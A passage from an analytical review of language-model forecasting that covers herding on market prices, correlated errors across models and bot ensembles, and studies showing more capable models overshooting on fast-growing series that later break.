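Following the market price is usually sensible when many people are trading and the question is close to being settled. In Tiwari and colleagues' combined forecast, the models' total weight was 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

A strong consensus is a harder case because many turning points begin as events that traders consider unlikely. In *TimeSeek*, Claude lost most of its 81 strong disagreements with near-certain markets. If a win means being closer to the outcome, the unlikely event happened in about 16 of them. Market prices had put the chance of each event below 10%, so if the prices were accurate, we would expect about eight at most. Claude's disagreement may therefore have been a useful warning, even though its forecasts were much too far from the market price.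 The same markets recur among the 81 cases, and leaked news could have helped Claude, so this needs a proper test.

The further a forecaster moves above the consensus, the more likely the event must be for the move to improve the forecaster's expected score. Moving from a market price of 5% to 40% improves the expected Brier score if the true chance is above 22.5%, the midpoint between the two. Moving only to 15% improves it if the true chance is above 10%. A forecaster with a weak signal of a crisis can therefore gain from a small departure from the consensus but lose from a large one.

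ForecastBench gives entrants little reason to learn to predict tenfold spikes in conflict events, because ignoring them would lose hardly any points. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports a base rate of 0.00, to two decimal places, for questions about such spikes, compared with 0.23 for questions about any increase.

A simpler risk is that the price is out of date. If a bank fails five days after ForecastBench records a price of 12%, the live price might be 40% by the time forecasts are due, and a model that copies the price in its prompt will still forecast 12%. A web search would fix that, but it wouldn't help if traders were slow to react.

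The order in which a model sees the evidence also matters. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their forecasts after showing the models the existing probability. The correlation between the models' forecasts and that probability rose from 0.60 to 0.84, and the average gap fell from 12.6 points to 7.2. The models' own accuracy improved slightly, but the amount they could add to the existing forecast fell by 53%. This is the best evidence here of herding in the strict sense, because the models' forecasts seem to have lost useful information as well as errors. Vaticinus Research found no such loss, but its models had almost nothing to add to the existing forecast in the first place.

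The wording of the prompt may limit the harm from showing models the crowd's forecast. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on whether companies would use particular words in earnings calls. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when prompted to treat the market's probability as a baseline to evaluate, and combining their forecasts with that probability improved accuracy further.

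Recording a system's first estimate also helps. If it estimates 35% before looking up the price and 14% after seeing a price of 12%, the final forecast alone would hide almost all of its initial disagreement with the market.

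## Do different models make the same errors?

Language models trained on much of the same text may make the same errors even without copying other forecasts. The more strongly their errors are correlated, the less it helps to average their forecasts.

### Averaging forecasts with correlated errors

Suppose the errors of n forecasts each have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

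σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, the second term vanishes and the variance approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.7, adding forecasts can remove at most 30% of the variance. The typical size of the error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it falls by at most 16%.

| Forecasts averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
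| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 274 | 0.004 | 0.203 | 0.701 |

*Variance of the average, as a share of the variance of a single forecast.*

With ρ at 0.7, adding a second forecast brings half of the possible improvement, and ten forecasts bring 90% of it. The formula also implies that n forecasts are worth n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ, or about 1.4 here. An analyst who asks ten such models about a recession and gets ten answers near 5% has learned little more than if she had asked only one.

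The formula covers only the variance of the errors. If every model puts the chance of a recession eight percentage points too low on average, the average of their forecasts will also be eight points too low. This is one reason some systems adjust the average afterward.

Running one model many times has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. Repeated runs of a model scattered almost independently around its typical answer, so averaging could remove the scatter, but not the model's typical error on each question. Other models tended to have similar errors. The correlation between two models' typical errors was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 on measures that limit the influence of extreme quantities. There was no clear evidence that models from the same family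 had more similar errors than models from different families. These results make a ρ of 0.7 realistic for this kind of question, though the models were small and were estimating facts, not forecasting events.

### Three developers, similar errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlation on real forecasting questions. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each of 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The prompt contained the question and its background but no crowd forecast, and told the models not to explain their reasoning.

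Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, averaging 0.77. The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro set aside the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78.

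Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a "single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. But the human figure comes from a 2014 paper on crowds, not from people answering the questions the models answered.

Errors measured against a yes-or-no outcome are correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two people each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the events happen. Both will be too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, almost the same as the models' 0.77. The models' correlation therefore doesn't show by itself that they misjudged the questions in the same way.

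The models' forecasts were quite different. Spiro's Brier scores, biases and correlations imply that GPT-4o and Claude typically differed by about 25 percentage points (the root mean square difference). They also imply that an average of all three models would have had a Brier score of about 0.150, which is better than the best single model, Claude (0.161), but far worse than the Metaculus crowd (0.084). Much of the remaining error was avoidable, although the crowd could follow the news and the models had only the question's background.

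Spiro estimates that three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, which is too high. By the formula above, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.18, and 1.3 is the limit as the number of models grows.

All three models also put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 points on average. Models with this bias could still give too little probability to abrupt change. Forecasting platforms ask about many dramatic events that never happen, and a model can overestimate most of them while underestimating a recession. These were also older models answering without visible reasoning.

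### Whether the models' errors have spread to people

If many people consult the same few models, the crowd could make the same errors as the models. Spiro looked for this effect around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open before and after it. For each question, Spiro compared the last crowd forecast before November 1, 2022 with the first one after February 1, 2023.

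The crowd's forecasts tended to move toward the models'. The gap between the models' forecast and the crowd's earlier forecast had a statistically significant correlation of 0.20 with the change in the crowd's forecast. But the models made their forecasts in 2025, when they may have known some of the outcomes, and the crowd was learning more about each question over time. Both could have been moving toward the truth independently.

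Spiro separated the two influences with a regression:

change in crowd forecast = β₀ + β₁(outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂(model forecast − earlier forecast)

The estimate of β₁, the effect of the gap between the outcome and the crowd's forecast, was 0.061 and highly significant. The estimate of β₂, the effect of the gap between the models' forecast and the crowd's, was 0.023 and not significant (p = 0.36). If the crowd was at 40%, the models forecast 70%, and the event later happened, the first effect would raise the crowd's forecast by about 3.7 points and the second by 0.7. Updating toward the truth therefore explains the shift without any influence from the models.

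The test could easily have missed a small influence. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and its 95% confidence interval for β₂ reached 0.073, or 2.2 points in the same example. The second reading also came only about two months after ChatGPT's launch. As Spiro notes, Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so they may be less likely than most people to defer to a model.

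Spiro's other test compared the subjects on which people and models made errors. The correlation between the two patterns fell from 0.87 to −0.28 after ChatGPT's release. It should have risen if people were absorbing the models' errors.

| Subject | Questions, before / after ChatGPT | Models' bias | Crowd's bias before | Crowd's bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
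| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

*Bias is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, in percentage points.*

Spiro attributes this to human biases that the models inherited from their training text. That fits the theory of pretraining, but the evidence is weak. Each correlation is based on only five data points, and the change between them was not statistically significant. Without the 16 earlier technology questions, the correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.55.

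The drop could also be an artifact. The study lists a single model bias for each subject, and if that figure pools both periods, it comes mostly from the earlier questions. If by chance unusually few of the earlier technology events happened, the models and the earlier crowd would both look too optimistic about technology, while the later crowd would not. The results provide no evidence that people have absorbed the models' errors, but they can't establish where those errors came from.

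### Which models make the best team

The early case for averaging language models' forecasts was that the models' varied training data and methods would make their errors partly cancel. For this reason, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) combined forecasts from 12 models. The combined forecasts were about as accurate as those of a tournament crowd of some 900 people.

Since then, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) has found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. On questions from one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little diversity among models from 20 providers.

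When models make the same errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote the ones that were right. A model that correctly predicts a recession could be outvoted in the same way.

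*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a weaker forecaster can help a team more than a stronger one that repeats what the team already has. Suppose a model's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally good model reduces the error variance to 0.95 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them with the forecasts of a worse model, whose errors have a variance of 1.2, reduces it to 0.82 if the correlation is 0.5.

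In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic Technologies looked for the best combination of five forecasts. They backtested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained on forecasting questions. They gathered evidence for each question in advance and drew three forecasts per model.

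They then scored all 101 ways of choosing five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. To measure how much each model mattered, they compared this combination with the best one that excluded that model. They used a log score, scaled so that a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

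| Model removed | Loss in the best possible team score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 points |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models. Those models made similar predictions, so they could replace one another. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the fine-tuned model to the mix gained about 2.7.

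The evidence for Grok 4 in particular is limited. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, which favors combinations that happened to do well. They also give no confidence intervals. Because each model was limited to three forecasts, no team could consist of a single model. They treat the ranking of the contributions as more reliable than the sizes.

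Models' forecasts may also be more independent when the models see different evidence. The survey describes research in which giving each model its own subset of the evidence avoided herding and led to more substantial revisions than giving every model the same evidence. It also reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model.

Other kinds of forecasting models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined the models that research teams used to forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States from July 2020 to December 2022. Combining the models improved the forecasts by 34%, compared with the 97% improvement that would have resulted if their errors had been independent and unbiased.

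### Ten good bots and 274 bots

The FutureEval tournaments on Metaculus show how team size affects live forecasting. Each season, Metaculus picks the ten most accurate bots and compares their combined forecast with the combined forecast of ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, it chose the bots by their results on separate questions, so luck on the comparison questions couldn't affect the choice. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

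The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
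| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, on a geometric average, than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. Wilson reports that the professionals still did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot that summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

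The bots did not reach this level by copying the professionals. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots and the bots' forecasts from one another. The bots also weren't given a crowd price, as entrants are for ForecastBench's market questions. But they could search the web, and some questions also appeared on the main Metaculus site, so a bot might still have found a public forecast on the same subject. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts.

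In summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten. Its median forecast gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals' forecast did. Correlation alone can't explain why the larger team did worse. Under the formula, adding equally good bots would bring smaller and smaller gains but would not make the average worse, so the added bots must have been weaker.

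Weak members can't fully explain the larger team's result either, because independent errors would mostly have cancelled out. Suppose 264 weak bots each have an error variance of 2, twice that of a good bot. If their errors were independent and unbiased, their average would have a variance of less than 0.01. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the variance would be 1.4, about twice the 0.73 for ten good bots with the same correlation. The most likely explanation is that the larger team added many weaker bots that tended to be wrong together.

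In the spring results, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten all scored around −2. The formula predicts this quick gain and plateau for highly correlated forecasts. Beyond ten bots, the score fell until it leveled off at about 50, a decline Wilson attributes to the lower skill of the added bots.

Even the leading bots used similar models. Wilson surveyed the people who built them, and the ten highest-placed respondents from outside Metaculus all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts. Nine of them used GPT-5.4. One bot on the spring team, nostreambot, included Grok because Grok's forecasts had a low correlation with those of other models.

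Metaculus ran more than 60 of the 173 spring bots, and these also shared a prompt. Eleven of them used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. The prompt for yes-or-no questions included the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is usually sound advice, since about two-thirds of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved "no". But before a turning point, it would push dozens of bots in the wrong direction at once, even though no bot could see another's forecast.

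## Tests on series that grow fast and then break

In May 2026 Merrill and colleagues published the most direct test of whether language models extend a trend past its turning point. They showed 29 models the early part of a series, with no crowd forecast, and asked for its later values. On series that grew ever faster and then broke, more capable models tended to have worse continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), mainly because the tops of their forecast ranges were much too high. But more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same series.

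### A game with a hidden future

Some of the evidence comes from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the game to test forecasting. Computer-controlled civilizations play for 60 turns, and a program then writes a report of about 300 lines listing each civilization's treasury, territory, cities and technologies, with their past values and a record of events. Models use the report to forecast the state of the game at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The researchers get the answers by running the rest of the game, so no model can have seen them in training.

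One question is how many cities a civilization called Komi, which has about 19 at turn 60, will have at turn 240. The model gives its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 40 means the model gives a 10% chance of more than 40 cities. Nine selected models made almost no mistakes on questions about the current turn, so misread reports don't explain their poor forecasts.

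Merrill and colleagues measured capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 29 models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 114, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 155. The researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between capability and accuracy. ρ is +1 if the more capable of any two models is always the more accurate, −1 if it is always the less accurate, and near zero if the two rankings are unrelated.

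The correlation (ρ) on CRPS was +0.67 at short horizons, −0.36 by turn 210 and −0.42 by turn 270. A correlation of −0.42 allows large exceptions. Among the nine selected models, o3 had the best average CRPS and Gemini 2.5 Pro the worst, although both score 147 on the capability index.

The reversal appeared only for quantities that can collapse.

| Quantity forecast for turn 270 | ρ between capability and accuracy |
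|---|---|
| Treasury | −0.46 |
| Territory | −0.36 |
| Population | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | −0.10 |
| Overall score | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | +0.22 |

Treasuries fell more than 40% below their peak in 91% of cases, while a civilization in this game can't lose technologies. Only the treasury result is statistically significant by itself, but the first four quantities together give a significant ρ of −0.50.

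### Why the same forecasts do well on yes-or-no questions

The game also came with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treasury would exceed some amount. ρ was +0.45 on those questions, using the Brier score. To rule out a difference between the two sets of questions as the explanation, Merrill and colleagues calculated the probability that each five-number forecast gave to an outcome above the typical result. For the four quantities that can collapse, the same forecasts produced a ρ of +0.50 on the Brier score and −0.51 on CRPS.

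A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two forecasters predict the number of cases a day in an outbreak four months from now, and the actual number turns out to be 2,000. To score five percentiles, one can use an approximation to CRPS given by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. It is the average, over the five, of

2 × (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y)

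where q is the forecast value, τ is its percentile written as a fraction, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ q} is 1 if the outcome is no higher than q and 0 otherwise.

| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 100 | 100 |
| 25th percentile | 200 | 300 |
| 50th percentile | 400 | 1,000 |
| 75th percentile | 700 | 20,000 |
| 90th percentile | 1,000 | 200,000 |
| Chance of more than 1,000 cases | 10% | 50% |
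| Brier score on "more than 1,000?" | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Approximate CRPS | 1,326 | 10,166 |

*Lower is better for both scores.*

The bold forecaster does much better on the yes-or-no question but has a CRPS almost eight times as bad. The 90th percentile alone accounts for 78% of that score. It does not affect the Brier score, because 200,000 and 2,000 are both more than 1,000.

The choice of threshold doesn't explain the difference. On measles data, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from a level that 10% of the actual outcomes fell below to one that 90% fell below, and more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine. CRPS adds up the Brier score over every threshold, so the reversal has to come mostly from levels higher than nearly anything that happened. The more capable models were better at judging whether an outbreak would pass a plausible size, but worse at estimating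 how big it could get. A health department deciding whether to open a ward might benefit from using them, but one that ordered beds to match the models' 90th percentile might order far too many.

Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at several high thresholds. Their claim that existing tests of language model forecasters use only threshold measures is slightly too strong, because *QuantSightBench* (2026) evaluates the ranges that models give.

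### Fast growth matters more than the crash

The game is too complicated to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected, and the rest, who have recovered. Each day brings

β × S × I / N new infections and γ × I recoveries

While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of about β − γ a day. On a day between 70 and 149, an intervention cuts β by 30% to 70%. Even without the intervention, growth would eventually stop as fewer people were left to infect. The models received 60 days of data from the rising phase, as unlabeled numbers, and forecast 30 to 210 days ahead.

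Extending the trend over such a period gives absurd results. If cases start at 1,000 a day and grow 10% daily, they reach about 490 billion a day after 210 days. The largest simulated population was one million, but the models weren't told that the numbers were disease cases or how many people could catch the disease.

On these epidemics, ρ was −0.62, but it was +0.61 on series that grew in a straight line and then suffered the same kind of crash. The paper reports the second result inconsistently. One appendix gives +0.52 and another reports no correlation, but more capable models did not do worse in any version. When the straight-line series dropped permanently instead of recovering, ρ was +0.70. A crash alone is therefore not enough to make more capable models do worse, and accelerating growth seems to be needed as well.

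Merrill and colleagues did not test series that keep growing fast. They argue that such a test would add little to the search for a cause, but it would help show whether the models' forecasts were unreasonable. All 50 epidemics turned, so a forecaster who gave continued growth a 10% chance lost points every time. If one fast-growing series in ten does keep growing, a 90th percentile close to the growth curve is about right, but a test that includes only the other nine will penalize it.

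### Larger models and instruction training

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability. To vary one thing at a time, Merrill and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each of the four models continued 100 simulated epidemics ten times, along with 100 series that grew in a straight line without a crash. The prompt contained only the numbers, because base models don't reliably answer a request for percentiles.

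| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight-line growth, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

*CRPS at 210 days ahead; lower is better. The trimmed mean leaves out extreme scores at both ends.*

Both size and instruction training made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the larger instruction-trained model did worst by far. Instruction training barely changed the smaller model's median score but made its score more than ten times worse on 41% of the epidemics. For the larger model the share was 63%, so its typical forecast was worse too. No epidemic showed a tenfold difference at 16 days ahead, but by 90 days the shares were 27% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger.

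This is good evidence that later training can damage long-range forecasts of fast-growing series, at least in Llama. We can't tell which part of the training is responsible, because Meta releases only the finished instruct models, after instruction tuning, preference feedback and safety training. Preference feedback is a plausible cause if it makes rare continuations rarer, as the theory predicts, and if a sudden halt is the rare continuation here. The setup also differs from ordinary forecasting, in which a model reasons about a question and states a range. The straight-line series had no crash, so comparing them with the epidemics doesn't separate the effect of fast growth from the effect of the break.

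### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

Real data mostly showed the same pattern. On 60 national COVID-19 series, ρ was −0.49. Merrill and colleagues also found that more capable models did worse on house prices in 19 American metropolitan areas and on prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, but they treat these results as indicating only direction because the samples are small. They found no relationship between capability and accuracy on influenza.

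The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew the trend had broken. Such series can show that the error exists but not how often a forecaster would encounter it. The measles data are better for estimating how often it occurs because they include every state and season with enough data and a peak of more than 50 cases. These 1,339 series cover 35 seasons in the United States from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The models saw 12 weeks of each series and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. At 16 weeks ahead ρ was −0.40, and at 20 weeks it was −0.41.

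These correlations are moderate, and the measles result depends on a few models. Without the three Mistral models, which have middling capability scores but were among the best forecasters, ρ at 16 weeks shrinks to −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant. The direction of the correlations is more robust than their size. Because many of the models are closely related, Merrill and colleagues repeatedly picked one at random from each of 16 families of releases, and ρ was negative for both measles and the game in all 10,000 draws.

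### How the forecast ranges moved

Merrill and colleagues traced most of the more capable models' extra error to the 90th percentile, which rose to follow the growth while the 10th percentile stayed about where it was. More capable models therefore gave wider ranges. They gave too much weight to continued growth, which differs from the usual overconfidence of giving too narrow a range.

This error is nearly the opposite of copying a calm consensus. At the top of a housing boom, a forecaster who copies the consensus predicts modest growth, while one who makes this error allows for prices to double and then double again, and both miss the fall. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a contrasting pattern in specialized forecasting models, whose central forecasts can shrink toward a flat line when a series is hard to predict.

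For turning points, the bottom of the forecast range matters at least as much as the top. Lee and colleagues, who built the game benchmark, report that by turns 240 to 270 about half of all treasuries had ended up below the 10th percentile, an outcome the models had given a 10% chance. More capable models did no better. Across the four quantities that can collapse, the correlation between capability and the share of outcomes below the 10th percentile was +0.01. This is clearer evidence of missed downturns than the CRPS reversal because it doesn't depend on enormous numbers or the choice of scoring rule.

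On measles, however, most forecasts were too low. Averaged over the models, 90% of the actual counts at 16 weeks were above the median forecast, and 79% were above the 90th percentile. The more capable models came closer to having 90% of outcomes below their 90th percentile. Merrill and colleagues suggest that raising the top of the range helps in the rare cases where outcomes reach it and hurts in the more common cases where they stay near the median. That may describe the game, where 61% of outcomes were below the 90th percentile and 44% below the median, but it doesn't fit measles, where the models usually predicted too little growth and occasionally predicted so much that those forecasts dominated the average score.

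### Knowing about the break but not using it

People usually know what they are forecasting, so Merrill and colleagues repeated some tests with the subject named. Naming the subject removed the reversal for COVID-19 and weakened it for house prices, measles and the simulated epidemics. It didn't help for hyperinflation, and an explicit hint about a change of regime made calibration worse.

The COVID-19 result may reflect memorization. Every model in the study was probably trained on a lot of text about the pandemic, so labeling the numbers as COVID-19 cases could have let a model recall when the waves peaked. Measles counts for one state in the 1930s are much harder to recall, so the smaller improvement on that series is probably a better guide to how much a label would help in forecasting a new epidemic.

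Hyperinflation is the strangest case because the models could recognize the historical episodes. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes, the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable model in the study, identified all 12. Both misses were for Indonesia in 1993–97, where the models correctly described the boom that preceded the currency's collapse. In one forecast for Brazil, a model mentioned a possible currency reform but still followed the trend. Brazil ended its hyperinflation in 1994 with a new currency, the real.

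A person might make the same mistake if they thought a reform was likely but couldn't say when it would come. But that uncertainty should lower the 10th percentile of the forecast, and the models' lower percentiles hardly moved. Merrill and colleagues don't explain why the models' knowledge didn't affect their forecasts, and leave that to a separate study of the models' internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines such activity when models answer questions about news events, not when they extend a series. News can warn of a break that the past numbers don't reveal, though agents that read the news sometimes rely on a broken pattern too.

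### How much depends on a few huge numbers

CRPS is measured in the units of the series, so an error of 10,000 cases counts a thousand times as much as an error of 10. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to scoring software, notes that average CRPS tends to depend mainly on the forecasts with the largest numbers. Changing the units can also change how two forecasters compare. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that converting wind speed into wind power changes the gap between two weather forecasts, although the forecasts contain the same information.

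For exponential growth, scoring in raw units also penalizes overshooting more than undershooting. Suppose two forecasters misjudge the daily growth rate by the same amount, ε, one too low and the other too high. Bosse and colleagues show that after t days the low forecast's error is e^(−εt) times the high forecast's. If ε is two percentage points, the low forecast's error after 90 days is about one-sixth as large as the high forecast's.

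Scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes measures errors as ratios, so forecasting half the actual number is as bad as forecasting double. In the two-forecaster example, the approximate CRPS on a natural log scale is 1.24 for the cautious forecaster and 0.86 for the bold one. The bold forecaster therefore does better on this scale, although its score on raw case counts was almost eight times worse.

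Bosse and colleagues scored seven models' COVID-19 forecasts for 32 European locations on both raw counts and a log scale, and the models' rankings changed with the scale. Scoring on raw counts heavily penalized forecasts of further growth after a peak, while scoring on the log scale gave more weight to missing the start of a rise. The choice of scale therefore affects which missed turning points count most against a model.

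In the measles test, five of the 28 models had a mean CRPS above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, while the best models scored around 400 at 16 weeks. A single forecast with a score of 134 million could produce a mean of 100,000 over 1,339 series. Spearman's ρ uses only the models' ranks, so it isn't affected by how far the last model is behind the others, but one wild forecast can still put a model last. Conventional epidemic models also make such forecasts. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023), which tests conventional models, uses a log scale because they often produce extreme outliers during exponential growth.

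Merrill and colleagues reply that the overshoots are the failure they set out to measure, and that correcting for them would hide it. That is a fair reply for anyone who has to act on the top of the range, but it is less convincing support for their title's claim that more capable models make worse forecasts, because those models were more accurate at every measles threshold the researchers tried.

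Two of the results depend less on rare outliers. Instruction training made most of the larger Llama model's epidemic forecasts at least ten times worse. In the game, the nine selected models' average scores differed only by a factor of about two. After the researchers put the game's quantities on a common scale, ρ for the four quantities that can collapse was still −0.49. The measles and COVID-19 correlations most need rescoring on a log scale.

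One weakness of the game is its small number of separate worlds. Lee and colleagues list 11, while Merrill and colleagues mention 55, perhaps because they count each civilization separately. If there were only 11 games, one war could determine the answers to many of the 330 questions at each horizon. The margins of error account for a different choice of models but not for a different set of games. The game also lacks a useful human comparison. In a pilot, ten people answered 24 of the numerical questions, and their combined forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

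### More reasoning and newer models

In the tests on epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation, Merrill and colleagues set nearly all the models to reason as little as possible. Longer reasoning might have led some of them to infer that the trend couldn't last, so the researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with long reasoning on 300 measles series. At 16 weeks, where their scores were between 520 and 628, Opus got 4 points worse, Sonnet improved by 5 and GPT-5.1 by 22. At 20 weeks no score moved by more than 6 points. GPT-5.1 improved by about 44 points at 8 and 12 weeks.

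This check was limited because the prompts named the disease, and naming it had already weakened the reversal. The game provides better evidence because 11 of the 28 models reasoned at their normal settings. Among those 11, ρ at turn 270 was −0.56, compared with −0.42 for all 28. With so few models, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that reasoning fixes the problem.

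Developers have since replaced most of these models. No one seems to have published a reply or a rerun on the newest models by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether the reversal persists. The trend in ρ is an unreliable guide to newer models, because a model that learned to expect fast growth to stop could reverse it again.

The closest later work, *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), tests models on an easier task, forecasting a break they have been told is coming. It contains 37,665 tasks built from simulations of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each task shows how a series responded to past events, such as a change in demand, and tells the model about one to come. The new event may repeat an old one or be more extreme than any before. The score is the percentage improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value.

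Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall scores, 72.5% and 70%, ahead of specialized forecasting models. But every model did much worse on unfamiliar events. Scores ranged from 48% to 85% when the event repeated an earlier one and from −7% to 50% when it went beyond anything in the history. Models scored higher when the history included more past events. The tasks were easier than forecasting a real regime change, because Ashok and colleagues made sure that each cause always pushed the series in the same direction.

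Lee and colleagues tried something similar in Freeciv by changing a saved game, either switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered game better on average when the prompt mentioned the change, but the gains were small, at most about 0.06. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast much worse when told of the real change. Its Brier score was 0.360, compared with 0.169 without any mention of a change and 0.165 with a meaningless one. Mentioning the real change clearly affected the forecasts, but the paper doesn't explain why it made them so much worse.

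## Real turning points: backtests and individual cases

Researchers can simulate as many breaks in a series as they like, but people want warnings of real ones, such as the crash of 2008. One way to test a model is to give it only the data available in early 2008 and ask for the chance of a recession. But leaving later news out of the prompt doesn't remove it from the model, because every current model was trained on text describing what happened next.

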